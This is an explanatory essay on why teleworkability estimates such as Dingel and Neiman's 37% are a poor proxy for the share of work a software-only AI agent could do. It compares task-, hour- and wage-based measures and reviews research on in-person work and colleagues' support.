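# Why a remote human worker is a poor proxy for a digitally confined AI

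## What teleworkability figures measure and why they are applied to AI

Work is teleworkable if a person can do it from home with a computer and an internet connection. A teleworkability figure is an estimate of the share of jobs, tasks or wages that such work makes up. The best-known figure dates from the spring of 2020, when millions of people stopped going to their workplaces to slow the spread of COVID-19. Since 2023, economists, forecasters and AI companies have also used teleworkability to measure how much work an AI without a body could take over. They reason that if a person can do a job through a screen, a sufficiently capable AI can do it too.

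An accountant who works from home and an AI might have the same laptop, software and passwords. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks and working conditions of nearly 1,000 occupations, lists 29 tasks for accountants (O*NET OnLine, *Accountants*). Most consist of reading and writing records: reconciling accounts, preparing adjusting entries, computing taxes, drafting budgets. A laptop is enough for these. But the list also includes inspecting cash on hand, examining inventory to verify the ledger, and auditing taxpayers on site. An accountant who works from home still gets these done, by driving to the warehouse twice a year or phoning a colleague who is already there. The accountant also has a bank account, a legal identity and perhaps a professional licence, all of which the AI lacks. But the AI might work through the books of several hundred clients in the time the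 accountant needs for one, and it might pay somebody near the warehouse to count the stock.

A *software-only agent*, or "digitally confined AI", is an AI system that has no body and acts only through computers and networks. Its *principal* is the person or company it acts for, whose name and accounts it uses and who is liable for what it does. If an accounting firm has the AI process invoices, the firm is the principal, because the money leaves its account and it is liable for a false payment. *Reach* is the share of existing work that a software-only agent could get done, by itself or by directing people and machines. If the agent pays a stranger to count stock in a warehouse, that work is within its reach, even though the agent never enters the building. A teleworkability figure is at best a first guess at reach.

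### How Dingel and Neiman built their figure

In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) set out to classify every occupation in the United States by whether people could do it from home. O*NET has no survey question on that, so they made rules of exclusion from surveys in which respondents describe their working conditions and the activities their work involves. An occupation counts as suitable for telework unless any one answer falls on the wrong side of a cut-off.

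A comparison by the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists seventeen such answers, each on a scale from 1 to 5. An occupation drops out if it scores above 4 for general physical activity, for handling and moving objects, for operating vehicles or controlling machines, or for repairing or inspecting equipment. Other answers concern working outdoors, walking or running a good deal, wearing protective equipment, and being exposed to disease or to minor burns and cuts. Two concern working directly with the public and dealing with physically aggressive people. The last rule removes occupations that use email too little. As the research group Epoch AI paraphrases some of the cut-offs, an occupation fails if its average member uses email less than once a month or deals with violent people at least once a week, or if most of its members work outdoors every day.

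The rest is arithmetic. Give each occupation *i* a value T of 1 if it survives all the rules and 0 if it does not, and let E be the number of people employed in it and w their average wage. Then:

- share of jobs = sum of (E × T) ÷ sum of E
- share of wages = sum of (E × w × T) ÷ sum of (E × w)

The first share came to 37% of US jobs and the second to about 46% of US wages, when calculated with employment data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This implies that the average teleworkable job paid roughly 45% more than the average non-teleworkable job. In *The number of people who can telework is higher than was estimated*, a summary for the Bureau, Hicks (2020) reports that the share of jobs that were teleworkable was above 45% in San Francisco, San Jose and Washington, DC, and 30% or less in Fort Myers, Grand Rapids and Las Vegas. Across countries, the share rose with income, from under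 25% in Mexico and Turkey to over 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom.

These figures measure how much work could feasibly be done from home, and they are a poor guide to how much actually is. In the 2018 American Time Use Survey, which Hicks cites, less than a quarter of full-time workers worked from home on an average day, and those who did typically spent well under half of their working hours there.

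Dingel and Neiman wanted to know how much employment could continue while people kept away from one another. Their rules suit that purpose, because nearly all of them describe something that prevents a person from working at home. Applying the same rules to an AI causes two problems. First, an occupation that passes the rules counts in full, including the parts done in person. The O*NET entry for accountants lists face-to-face discussion among the conditions of the work, but none of the seventeen rules refers to it. This hardly matters in a pandemic, because an accountant who postpones a stock count is still employed. Second, an occupation that fails the rules counts for nothing, including the parts that software could do. Software cannot catch a disease, but exposure to infection is enough to exclude hospital nurses, along with all their notes, schedules and discharge letters.

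The choice of rules also involves judgement. Dey, Frazis, Loewenstein and Piccone later revised the list, and the Bureau presents their version alongside the original. They dropped the rules on infection, protective equipment and working directly with the public, and added others on standing, using the hands to handle objects or controls, and whether the job involves computers at all. Both lists are meant to identify jobs that people can do from home.

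Teleworkability figures built for the pandemic also do not show whether people can do a job as well from home as in person. Epoch AI points out that the pandemic changed people's standards for adequate remote service. Doctors saw patients over video, for example, and the care may have been worse in ways that the official statistics missed.

### From pandemic planning to forecasts about AI

The comparison between remote workers and AI became prominent in the year after ChatGPT's release. In August 2023 Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist known for research on working from home, told a webinar that a fully remote version of himself would be easy to imitate, because AI could approximate his image and voice and ChatGPT could supply much of the conversation. His prediction about jobs was narrower: he expected AI to threaten "relatively low-level things like call centers, data entry, payroll" within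 three to five years, according to *WFH guru Nick Bloom says A.I. is already coming for fully remote jobs* (Thier, 2023), an article in *Fortune*. He thought AI would probably make people who came to the office two or three days a week more productive. *Fortune* later changed its headline to clarify that the warning covered only fully remote, repetitive work.

Bloom's argument rests on presence. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2025) quotes a remark from the same year in which Bloom advised people to find a role with some in-person contact, even if only every other month, because meeting or mentoring colleagues "creates an activity that AI cannot do". An AI lacks this contact, but many people whose jobs pass Dingel and Neiman's rules do meet their colleagues that often.

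In October 2023, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne wrote in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* that "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be potentially automated". This revised their view from ten years earlier, when they estimated that 47% of jobs were exposed to automation and treated work that needs social intelligence as safe. Chatbots had since shown that much of the social work done on a screen could be automated.

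Frey and Osborne qualified the rule for two reasons. Language models made things up, which put the reputation of any company using them at risk, and long-standing business relationships depended on trust that people build in person. They therefore expected firms to use AI mainly for transactions. The concern about invented facts is specific to the models of 2023. The concern about trust is more lasting because it is about what customers want, and it would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

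The same paper also contains an argument against counting tasks at all. Electric street lights, switched on at each lamp at first and later from a substation, removed the climbing from lamplighters' work without anyone building a robot that could carry a ladder. An analyst who had checked which of the lamplighter's tasks a machine could perform would have concluded that the job was safe. A physical task that looks out of reach for a software-only agent may likewise disappear once someone reorganises the work around it.

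In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new hire, messages colleagues on Slack, uses the company's software and works independently for weeks to finish a project. He expected such systems by 2027 and thought they would be able to automate nearly all cognitive jobs, which he described as "all jobs that could be done remotely".

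The idea is appealing partly for practical reasons. Aschenbrenner argued that weaker systems need a lot of work on procedures and infrastructure before they are useful, whereas a drop-in worker needs almost none. A company that employs remote workers already has the channels an AI would work through, such as shared documents, chat and a ticketing system. This is a good reason to expect AI to be adopted first where remote work is common, but it does not show that AI and remote workers can do the same work.

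In an analysis for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett then forecast what would happen to the economy if AI took over remote work and nothing else. He reasoned that robotics was progressing more slowly than software, so a large share of knowledge work might be automated before physical jobs. He estimated for himself how much work can be done remotely, counting tasks where Dingel and Neiman had counted occupations, and suggested that the two results differed because the pandemic study and the AI forecast had different purposes.

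By 2025, AI developers and researchers were using the idea in tests of AI progress. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) takes whole projects from online freelance platforms and uses success on them to measure how far AI can automate remote work. *GDPval* (2025), a test from OpenAI, covers "predominantly digital" occupations picked from nine large sectors of the US economy. OpenAI counted an occupation as predominantly knowledge work if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks involved no physical or manual labour. An occupation can therefore qualify even if 40% of its tasks are physical, and a perfect score on the digital tasks would not cover the physical ones.

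Direct evidence on whether remote work and automation coincide is mixed. *Are Software Automation and Teleworkers Substitutes?* (Baldwin and Okubo, 2023) plotted Dingel and Neiman's teleworkability scores against Frey and Osborne's 2013 automation scores and found no clear correlation. This result deserves little weight because the automation scores are much older than current AI, and the accompanying table lists cooking, construction and mining among the jobs that are easy to do remotely, which suggests a sorting error.

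Schubert's evidence is more recent and more careful. Using US job postings, Schubert compared the tenth of firms most exposed to generative AI with a matched group whose remote hiring had followed a similar course before ChatGPT. After its release, the exposed firms cut their remote hiring by about 19% relative to that group. Schubert's explanation is that the tasks left to humans after automation need more judgement and more guidance from managers, which is easier to give in an office. If so, remote hiring can fall even where no AI has replaced a remote worker, although the result also fits the idea that AI competes with remote workers first.

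### Three questions that the figure blurs

When someone reads "37% of jobs are teleworkable" as "AI could take over 37% of jobs", three separate questions receive a single answer.

One question is what an agent can do through a screen. This is the closest to the question Dingel and Neiman asked, but the two match only loosely, because they classified whole occupations and the workers in them can leave the house.

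Another is what other parties will let an AI do. The accountant's client has to hand over the records, the bank has to accept the payment instruction, and the tax office has to accept the return. None of this depends on how well the AI understands accounting. Informal cooperation can fail as well. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a remark reproduced in Willison (2026) that many people at OpenAI connect ChatGPT to the company's chat system, but their colleagues dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would gladly do if the coworker asked. If this happens inside a company that builds the technology, it probably happens elsewhere. Remote workers rely on this goodwill every day, but teleworkability figures don't measure it.

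The last question is how much output would result. If the AI closes a client's books in a minute but the stock count still takes a week, the accounts will take a week. The count is a bottleneck, a part of the job that does not speed up and so limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Whether bottlenecks limit whole economies in this way depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another, and Barnett's forecast of very large growth depends on the view that they mostly do not. A share of jobs or wages cannot show how much output would result, because it describes how work is divided today, at today's speeds and prices.

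Estimating an AI's reach from a teleworkability figure, and then its output from that reach, takes several corrections, some of which raise the estimate while others lower it.

| Correction | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of starting figure | Up or down | Jobs, tasks and wages give different shares |
| In-person work and colleagues on site | Down | Remote workers still travel and rely on people who are there |
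| Hired people and machines | Up | An agent can pay for or direct physical work |
| Contracts, accounts and licences | Down | Some acts require a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued |
| Speed, numbers and copying | Up | Software can work faster than a person and in many copies |
| From reach to output | Up or down | The work that does not speed up may hold back the rest |

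## Choosing a starting figure: jobs, tasks or wages

Dingel and Neiman's estimate that 37% of US jobs can be done entirely from home is the best-known starting figure, but it is poorly suited to questions about AI. Because it counts whole occupations, it overstates a software-only agent's reach by including physical tasks in remote-capable jobs, such as an accountant's stock counts, and understates it by leaving out digital tasks in other jobs, such as a nurse's discharge letters.

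Jobs that mix physical and digital tasks are common. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, sorted O*NET's tasks by how much physical activity they require. Even in computer and mathematical occupations, 6% of tasks were easy enough for current AI but involved sensing, moving through or handling the physical world. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, had language models rate which O*NET tasks need a body. By their ratings, every task needs a body in only 47 of the 894 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons. The other 847 had at least some work that can be done through a computer.

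### Five answers from one small economy

Suppose an economy has 100 workers in three occupations, all working the same hours. Only the accountants could do their jobs from home.

| Occupation | Workers | Salary | Tasks on the list | Digital tasks | Hours spent on digital tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 20 | $80,000 | 10 | 8 | 90% |
| Nurses | 30 | $80,000 | 10 | 4 | 20% |
| Cleaners | 50 | $40,000 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

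There are at least five ways to state how much of this economy's work is digital:

- Teleworkable jobs: 20 ÷ 100 = 20%
- Wages of teleworkable jobs: $1.6 million ÷ $6 million = 27%
- Digital tasks: 12 ÷ 30 = 40%
- Hours spent on digital tasks: (20 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.2) ÷ 100 = 24%
- Wages paid for those hours: ($1.6 million × 0.9 + $2.4 million × 0.2) ÷ $6 million = 32%

The job share is 4 points below the share of hours because it counts the accountants' physical work as digital, which adds 2 points, and omits the nurses' digital work, which subtracts 6. With more accountants and fewer nurses, it could have been too high instead.

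The task share is the highest of the five because the nurses' four digital tasks are quick and because the accountants' list counts as much as the cleaners', although there are far more cleaners. Weighting by pay raises the share of hours from 24% to 32% because the cleaners, who do no digital work, earn half as much as everyone else.

### Barnett's count of tasks

In the analysis for Epoch AI, Barnett used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to classify every task in O*NET by whether a person could do it remotely, based on the task's description. GPT-4o labelled 34% of tasks as remote. Barnett checked a small random sample of the labels, and they seemed accurate.

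The 34% is close to Dingel and Neiman's 37%, but Barnett's occupation-level figures were much lower. Only 13% of occupations had all of their five most important tasks labelled remote, and 18% had all of their three most important tasks labelled remote.

If every occupation were either wholly remote or wholly on site, roughly 34% of occupations would pass both tests. If remote tasks were scattered at random across occupations, about 4% would pass the three-task test (0.34³) and under 1% the five-task test (0.34⁵). The actual results lie in between, so remote tasks cluster in certain occupations, but many of them belong to jobs whose other important tasks have to be done on site.

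Barnett was surprised by the gap between 37% and his own figures of 13% and 18%, and attributed it to the studies' different purposes and to lower standards for remote services during the pandemic. That is plausible, but the 37% is also a share of workers, whereas Barnett's figures are shares of occupations, so an occupation with 2,000 workers counts as much as one with two million. Barnett's test is also stricter, because an occupation fails if even one of its top five tasks is on-site.

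A more serious weakness of the 34% figure is that it weights every task equally, regardless of pay. Barnett then used this figure as the share of remote work in a model of the whole economy, where a share of pay would have been more natural. If Barnett's remote tasks had the same 45% pay premium as Dingel and Neiman's teleworkable jobs, they would account for about 43% of wages.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, asked language models how far AI could speed up each O*NET task, without supplying any evidence. Changing only the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed more than 20% of the labels. Barnett also relied on one model's judgement. But judging whether a task needs somebody on site is easier than judging how much time AI would save,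 and models do it more consistently. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink put their physical test to three models, any two of them agreed on about 94% or 95% of tasks.

### From tasks to hours and pay

Going from a share of tasks to a share of hours requires knowing how long workers spend on each task, which O*NET does not record. It does record how often they do it. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, used these answers to estimate how work divides among the tasks of each occupation. They converted each answer into a number of times per year, from 1 for the rarest tasks to 260 for daily ones and 2,080 for those that recur every hour or more. They also allowed for workers who never do the task. Then:

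share of a task = times per year for that task ÷ times per year for all tasks in the occupation

Tasks take up unequal shares of a job's work. The median occupation has 19 tasks, so three tasks of average size would make up 16% of the work. Across occupations, the three largest tasks make up about 31%. A figure that counts every task equally therefore gives too much weight to tasks people rarely do.

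Bouquet and Sheffi also measured how weighting by pay changes the result. They calculated the share of all work made up of tasks that software built on language models could speed up. That share was 42% when weighted by employment and about 52% when weighted by wages. Both calculations used the same tasks and labels, so the difference of about ten points comes entirely from the weights.

The method's weak point is its assumption that every task takes the same amount of time each time it is done. If an accountant spends one week a year counting stock, the formula gives that week the same weight as a single invoice. It therefore makes an occupation look more digital than it is when the physical tasks are rare but slow, and less digital when the rare, slow tasks are digital, such as writing a long report.

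Wage shares need a further assumption, because employers pay for jobs, not tasks. When a surgeon types up notes, a wage share counts the time at a surgeon's rate, although a typist would do it for much less. A wage share therefore measures what employers now pay for the hours people spend on digital work, not what that work would cost if bought separately.

### How measures made for AI treat physical work

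Researchers have since built measures specifically for AI, mostly from the same O*NET tasks. Many are *exposure indices*, which score tasks or occupations by how much of the work AI could do or speed up. They differ a good deal in how much physical work a task can involve and still count as exposed.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink studied which tasks AI could learn by reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises a task and receives a score for the result. Since this training happens in software, they first removed physical tasks. A task passes if someone can do it "primarily through digital means" and fails if it "irreducibly requires physical embodiment". With their main model, 43.9% of tasks failed this test and 56.1% passed. With the two other models, 42.8% and 43.5% failed.

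This is 22 points more than Barnett's 34%, though both figures come from nearly the same list of tasks. The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference. Barnett asked whether a task can be done remotely or must be done in person, and people hold many conversations in person that they could hold by video. Mental health counsellors score above the median on the reinforcement-learning index, which would be unlikely if their conversations with clients had failed the physical test. But the two studies also used different models, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

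Tasks that pass then receive a score from 0 to 100 for how well they suit reinforcement learning, and the average occupation scores 29. This score rates suitability and does not mean that AI could do 29% of the work, so only the 56.1% is usable as a starting figure for reach.

The November 2026 index in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) treats a task as unexposed if more than half of it is physical or depends on dealing with people face to face. A task that is two-fifths physical can therefore still count in full if AI halves the time it takes. OpenAI used a looser rule to choose occupations for *GDPval*, because its 60% threshold for digital work applies to the whole occupation. Workers in the 44 occupations chosen earn $3 trillion a year, but if each occupation had only just met the threshold, digital tasks would account for only about $1.8 trillion of that.

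The 60% is not a share of hours either, because OpenAI weighted each task by the average of its ratings for relevance, importance and frequency. On the frequency scale, which runs up to 7, an hourly task rates at most seven times as high as a yearly one. Bouquet and Sheffi's method gives the hourly task 2,080 times the weight of the yearly one. So an occupation could count as digital under one set of weights and not under the other.

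Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga dealt with mixed tasks by splitting them. For the O*NET task "diagnose and repair heating systems", for example, they classified the diagnosis as purely digital and the repair as physical, using O*NET's list of more detailed activities. This turned about 18,800 tasks into 23,850 smaller units. Splitting removes more of the hidden physical work than a majority rule does, but the diagnosis is purely digital only if somebody or something has already sent the readings to the computer.

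### What the measures let the AI use

An AI that cannot log in is unable to do some tasks that are entirely digital. Barnett's labels don't account for this, because they describe what a human can do remotely, and a human employee has accounts and a legal identity. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink ask whether a task's setting can be simulated and whether software can operate the tools, but they leave legal obstacles aside.

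The instructions for the November 2026 index are more explicit. The AI may browse the web, use ordinary office software and enter internal systems through a browser with the worker's own credentials. It may not use private systems it has no credentials for, physical sensors or actuators (devices such as motors that act on the physical world), or custom connections to a company's databases. The instructions also assume that a worker with average skills is using the AI to do the task. Mouchel and colleagues therefore measured how much AI helps a person who supplies the identity, the permissions and, where necessary, the physical presence. An agent working without such a person would have less access to both computer systems and the physical world.

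The result depends strongly on how much access to company systems the AI is assumed to have. A task scores 1 if AI as it stands could halve the time needed, and 0 if it could not. Tasks that would need further software, deeper integration or image understanding get a score in between, by default 0.5. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by Bouquet and Sheffi's time shares. In the version without data on actual AI use, 39.0 million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. That number falls to 13.9 million if the in-between tasks score 0, and rises to 48.7 million if they score 1. Evidence about AI cannot settle which number is right, because they differ only in how much credit is given for software that nobody has built yet.

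*GDPval* avoids most questions of access. Its tasks come with all the necessary files, and OpenAI left out work that needs proprietary software, personal data or communication between people. OpenAI applied these exclusions when choosing tasks but not when choosing occupations, so even a perfect score would not cover some of the digital work in those occupations.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rated legal and professional barriers on a separate scale. They found that 40.2% of US labour time goes to tasks that are purely digital, easy enough for current AI and free of such barriers. Professional standards or regulation are a barrier for almost another fifth of labour time.

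### Why the share of jobs depends on the threshold

A job share also needs a threshold, since almost every job is a mixture. Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a report from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the whole distribution for the United States:

| Share of the job that AI could do | Share of jobs |
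|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Some, but less than half | 29% |
| At least half | about 42% |
| of which 90% to 99% | more than a quarter of all jobs |
| of which all | about 1% of all jobs |

The share of jobs AI can do can be read from this table as 1%, 42% or 71%, depending on whether a job counts when AI can do all of it, at least half of it or any part of it. Dingel and Neiman's 37% also depends on a threshold, but that threshold is harder to see because it is spread over seventeen survey answers.

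Arnon also estimated that 40% of labour income is exposed to generative AI. Arnon did not separately test whether a task requires a body or access. The estimate relies on labels that Eloundou and colleagues made with GPT-4 in 2023 to rate how much of each task an AI could complete well. Physical tasks score low because a language model cannot do them, but so do digital tasks that seemed too hard for the AI of the time. The 29% of jobs with nothing to automate may therefore include digital work that current models can do.

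The cut-off matters here too. The economist Daron Acemoglu had earlier estimated about 20% from the same labels. His figure was lower mainly because he gave no weight to tasks of which AI could do between 50% and 90%, while Arnon counted them at 70%. When Arnon also gave some weight to tasks of which AI could do less than 50%, the result rose to 48%.

| Measure | Headline figure | Physical work | Access |
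|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 34% of tasks | Leaves out tasks that need someone on site | That of a human remote worker |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | 56.1% of tasks pass the physical test | Leaves out tasks that need a body | Legal obstacles ignored |
| Mouchel and colleagues | 39.0 million workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 | Leaves out tasks that are more than half physical | The worker's own logins; half credit for deeper integration |
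| *GDPval* | 44 occupations earning $3 trillion | Up to 40% of an occupation's weighted tasks | All files supplied |
| Arnon | 40% of labour income | No separate test | No separate test |
| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | 40.2% of labour time | Splits mixed tasks and leaves out the physical part | Leaves out work behind legal or professional barriers |

### A rule for choosing, and the main trap

The best starting figure for an estimate of reach is the share of hours or wages that goes to digital tasks. Hours are better for estimating how much work an agent could do, and wages are better for questions about money. The share of jobs is useful mainly for estimating how many people have almost entirely digital jobs, and it should be reported with the threshold used to count a job as digital.

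The labels should come from a study that asked only whether a task is physical. Exposure labels also contain a judgement about what the AI of a certain year could do, which goes out of date, and often one about access, which needs a correction of its own. The calculation is the one behind Dingel and Neiman's wage share with one change. In place of T, which was 1 or 0 for a whole occupation, it uses D, the fraction of the occupation's hours that goes to digital tasks:

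starting figure = sum of (E × w × D) ÷ sum of (E × w)

As before, E is the number of people employed in an occupation and w is their average wage. Leaving out w gives the share of hours. Barnett has published labels for each task, as have Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, and Bouquet and Sheffi's method supplies the weights for about 12,500 tasks. Someone without time for the full calculation can use 34% as a low starting figure and 56% as a high one. Both figures count tasks equally, and weighting by pay would probably raise them.

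The main mistake at this point is to subtract the physical work that remote workers do from a task-level figure, which already excludes the physical tasks that O*NET lists. For example, O*NET lists examining inventory as one of an accountant's tasks, so a study that labels it as physical has already removed it. In the economy of 100 workers, the share of hours is 24%, and subtracting the accountants' 2 points of physical work again would wrongly reduce it to 22%. The subtraction is right only for someone who starts from the job share of 20%, and that person must also add the nurses' 6 points.

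Access barriers can also be counted twice. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's 40.2% already excludes work behind legal and professional barriers, so a later deduction for licences would subtract much of that work again.

The remaining deduction from a task-level figure is for physical work that the labels missed. Some of this work is part of mainly digital tasks, such as a report that requires a site visit. The rest does not appear in O*NET because it consists of small favours from colleagues who happen to be in the building.

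## Subtracting what remote workers do in person and through colleagues on site

Remote jobs include many small physical acts that task labels leave out and that a software-only agent cannot do itself. People who work from home occasionally go to the office for training or a planning meeting. An insurance adjuster looks at a damaged roof before writing the report. A consultant visits a client who prefers to meet in person. Remote workers also open post, scan paper forms, plug in routers and send back broken laptops, and some have to appear before a judge, a planning board or a building inspector.

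### How much of their work remote workers do at home

Most people who work remotely do so for only part of the week. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues ask US workers each month where they spent each full working day of the previous week. Their *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (2026) shows that in the year to August 2026, hybrid employees, who split the week between home and their employer's premises, outnumbered fully remote ones by two to one.

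The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds a more even split between fully and partly remote workers. It estimates that 35.4 million people teleworked in 2025, 53% of them for only some of their hours. The Bureau includes part-time and self-employed workers and counts hours, while Barrero and colleagues' split covers full-time employees and counts full days. These differences may explain part of the gap. The Council of Economic Advisers compared the two surveys in *How Remote Work is Reshaping the Economy* (2025) but could not say why the Bureau's survey shows less remote work overall.

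| Who | Fully remote | Partly remote | Not remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time employees, year to August 2026 (Barrero and colleagues' survey) | 12% | 26% | 62% |
| Everyone at work, 2025 (the Bureau's survey) | 10.5% | 11.9% | 77.6% |

Most remote workers in the Bureau's data still went to a workplace some of the time, but fully remote workers did about 65% of all the hours worked at home. Partly remote workers averaged 17.3 hours a week at home and fully remote workers averaged 37.0. The 65% comes from multiplying these averages by the number of people in each group.

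People who teleworked in March 2026 did 65.6% of their working hours at home, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average weekly hours of work and percent of hours teleworked* (2026). The other third is best treated as a rough upper limit on their physical work, because much of an office day consists of the same typing and calls as a day at home, and many people go in only because their employer requires it.

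Job advertisements show even less remote work. For *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (August 2026), Hansen, Lambert and colleagues trained a language model on 30,000 human classifications and applied it to nearly 600 million postings in five countries. By mid-2026, about 9–10% of US postings offered at least one remote day a week, counting both hybrid and fully remote jobs. Based on the postings they read, the researchers think hybrid jobs are more common, but they did not measure the split.

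In the occupations that Dingel and Neiman classified as teleworkable, an average of only 16% of US postings in 2025 offered any remote work. The other 84% do not necessarily need somebody on site, because some employers allow remote work without advertising it. Hansen and colleagues also found large differences between employers hiring for the same occupations in the same industry, which suggests that company policy matters as well as the tasks.

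Some occupations are still mislabeled. Dingel and Neiman's rules classify travel agents as unable to work remotely, yet about a third of advertisements for them offer remote work. The rules classify kindergarten teachers as able to work remotely, because they can teach by video, but their job postings are among the least likely to offer it. Schools went back to the classroom as soon as they could. An AI teaching small children through a screen would face much the same difficulty as a remote teacher, so kindergarten teaching needs a deduction that a feasibility test misses.

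### What colleagues on site contribute

Remote workers also depend on people in the building. A network administrator at home asks someone to restart a server that has stopped responding. A buyer asks someone in the warehouse whether a shelf is really empty, because the stock system shows twelve items on it. A project manager hears from a colleague that a customer left yesterday's meeting annoyed, which isn't in the minutes. Each favour takes a colleague a few minutes and is unlikely to appear in either person's job description.

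Schubert found that firms that embraced remote work during the pandemic also created in-office jobs to lead and assist their remote teams, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You*. These firms hired proportionately more information-processing experts, and more managers with communication and team-building skills. People on site therefore produce part of what looks like the output of remote jobs.

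An agent that takes over a remote job could use the same support, and Schubert found that these firms have adopted generative AI faster than similar firms. But the support has to remain, and the people who provide it have to respond to the agent. OpenAI's staff were reluctant to help a coworker's ChatGPT, which suggests that people sometimes won't. Every task on the administrator's own list may be digital, but an agent doing that job still can't continue if nobody will restart the server for it.

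### What people lose when they work apart

People can see the favours they ask for, but it is harder to see what they learn simply by sitting near one another. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023; revised June 2026) measured some of this learning among software engineers at a large online retailer, where colleagues review code and leave written comments before it goes live. Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart, often because there was no free desk nearby when a new member joined. The office closures of 2020 suddenly made this difference irrelevant, so the researchers could estimate the effect of proximity by comparing how feedback changed in the two groups. They used data on 1,055 engineers and 174,014 comments.

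While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team received 23.9% more comments on each program than engineers on split teams. After the closures, the feedback they received fell by 18.3% relative to the split teams, or about 1.5 comments per program. Feedback from people outside the team showed no such difference, so it is unlikely that the teams that sat together got more comments because their work needed more review.

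Engineers whose teammates were a ten-minute walk away received no more feedback than those whose teammates were spread across the country. Even teammates who shared a building exchanged 14.5% less feedback if one member of their team sat elsewhere. The researchers attribute this to a norm of "one Zoom, all Zoom", under which everybody joined a meeting by video if one person could not attend in person.

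An 18% fall in comments does not imply that output fell by the same amount. Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates, because helping others takes time. Sitting together improved quality, mainly for newer and younger staff. Once the company required three office days a week, engineers whose teams were in the same place became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than engineers on scattered teams. This is a large effect, since such bugs occurred in 3.5% of all programs.

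Remote work also changes who talks to whom across a company. Yang, Holtz and colleagues, in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, studied Microsoft before and after it sent its staff home in March 2020. Some employees had already been working from home, so any change in their behaviour came from the pandemic and not from the move. Subtracting that change from the change among former office workers leaves the effect of remote work. The study covered about 61,000 US employees from December 2019 to June 2020, according to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?*

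The share of collaboration time that employees spent with contacts in other groups fell by about a quarter. Total hours in meetings and calls fell by 5%, while email and instant messages increased. Many of the effects came as much from having remote colleagues as from working remotely oneself. But the study covers only the first months of an unusual year, and it measures communication, so it cannot show whether the work got worse.

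Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly paired 602 people, had each pair meet either in person or by video, and asked them to think of creative uses for a product. The video pairs produced significantly fewer ideas but were better at picking out their best one, according to Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity*. Nearly 1,500 telecommunications engineers in five countries then did a similar exercise for their employer. The pairs who met in person again came up with more creative ideas, but the ideas they finally chose were about as good as those the video pairs chose.

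Research teams show a similar pattern over a longer period. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) analysed 20 million scientific papers and 4 million patent applications. It classed a work as disruptive if later authors tended to cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on. As the distance between team members rose from zero to more than 600 kilometres, the share of disruptive papers fell from 28% to 22%, and the share of disruptive patents fell from 67% to 55%.

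Most of that difference has other causes, such as differences between distant and local teams in size, field and experience. When the researchers controlled for these and for the individual authors, the shares fell only from 20.4% to 19.5% for papers and from 58.2% to 56.5% for patents.

Using the contribution statements attached to 89,575 papers, Lin and colleagues found that the same scientist helped conceive the research in 63% of cases when the team was in one city, and in 51% when it was spread out. The chance of performing the experiments barely changed. Their explanation is that early ideas rest on knowledge that people find hard to put into words, while later stages rely on knowledge already written down. Frey, one of those colleagues, had proposed with Osborne that a task people can do remotely can potentially be automated. That rule may therefore hold better for the later stages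 of a project than for its beginning.

The best evidence that time apart can be harmless comes from a randomised trial by Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. Stanford's *Hybrid work is a win-win-win for companies, workers* (2024) describes the trial, which covered 395 managers and 1,217 other graduate employees. For six months, those born on odd-numbered days could work from home two days a week, and the rest came in for all five. The researchers found no difference in performance reviews or promotions over periods of up to two years. Resignations fell by a third in the hybrid group.

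However, the hybrid employees still spent three days a week with their colleagues. The trial found no measurable harm from two days apart, but it did not test five, and an agent is apart from its colleagues on all five. Bloom describes the research on fully remote work as mixed and leaning negative, which he attributes to poor management.

### What carries over to an AI

Many remote workers once worked in an office and retain what they learned there. Emanuel and colleagues found that engineers with more experience on teams that sat together continued to write better code after everyone had switched to remote work. A teleworkability figure therefore describes what people with office experience can do from home, and a software-only agent has no such experience.

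How much an agent misses depends on what the engineers had learned. Some of it was general skill, such as how to structure code, which an AI can get from its training. The rest was knowledge of the company, such as how its internal tools work. An agent starting at the company is probably most like an experienced programmer in the first week of a new job, and the evidence on such people is mixed. Older female engineers who were new to the retailer received noticeably less feedback when they stopped working near their colleagues, but among men the effect was concentrated in the young.

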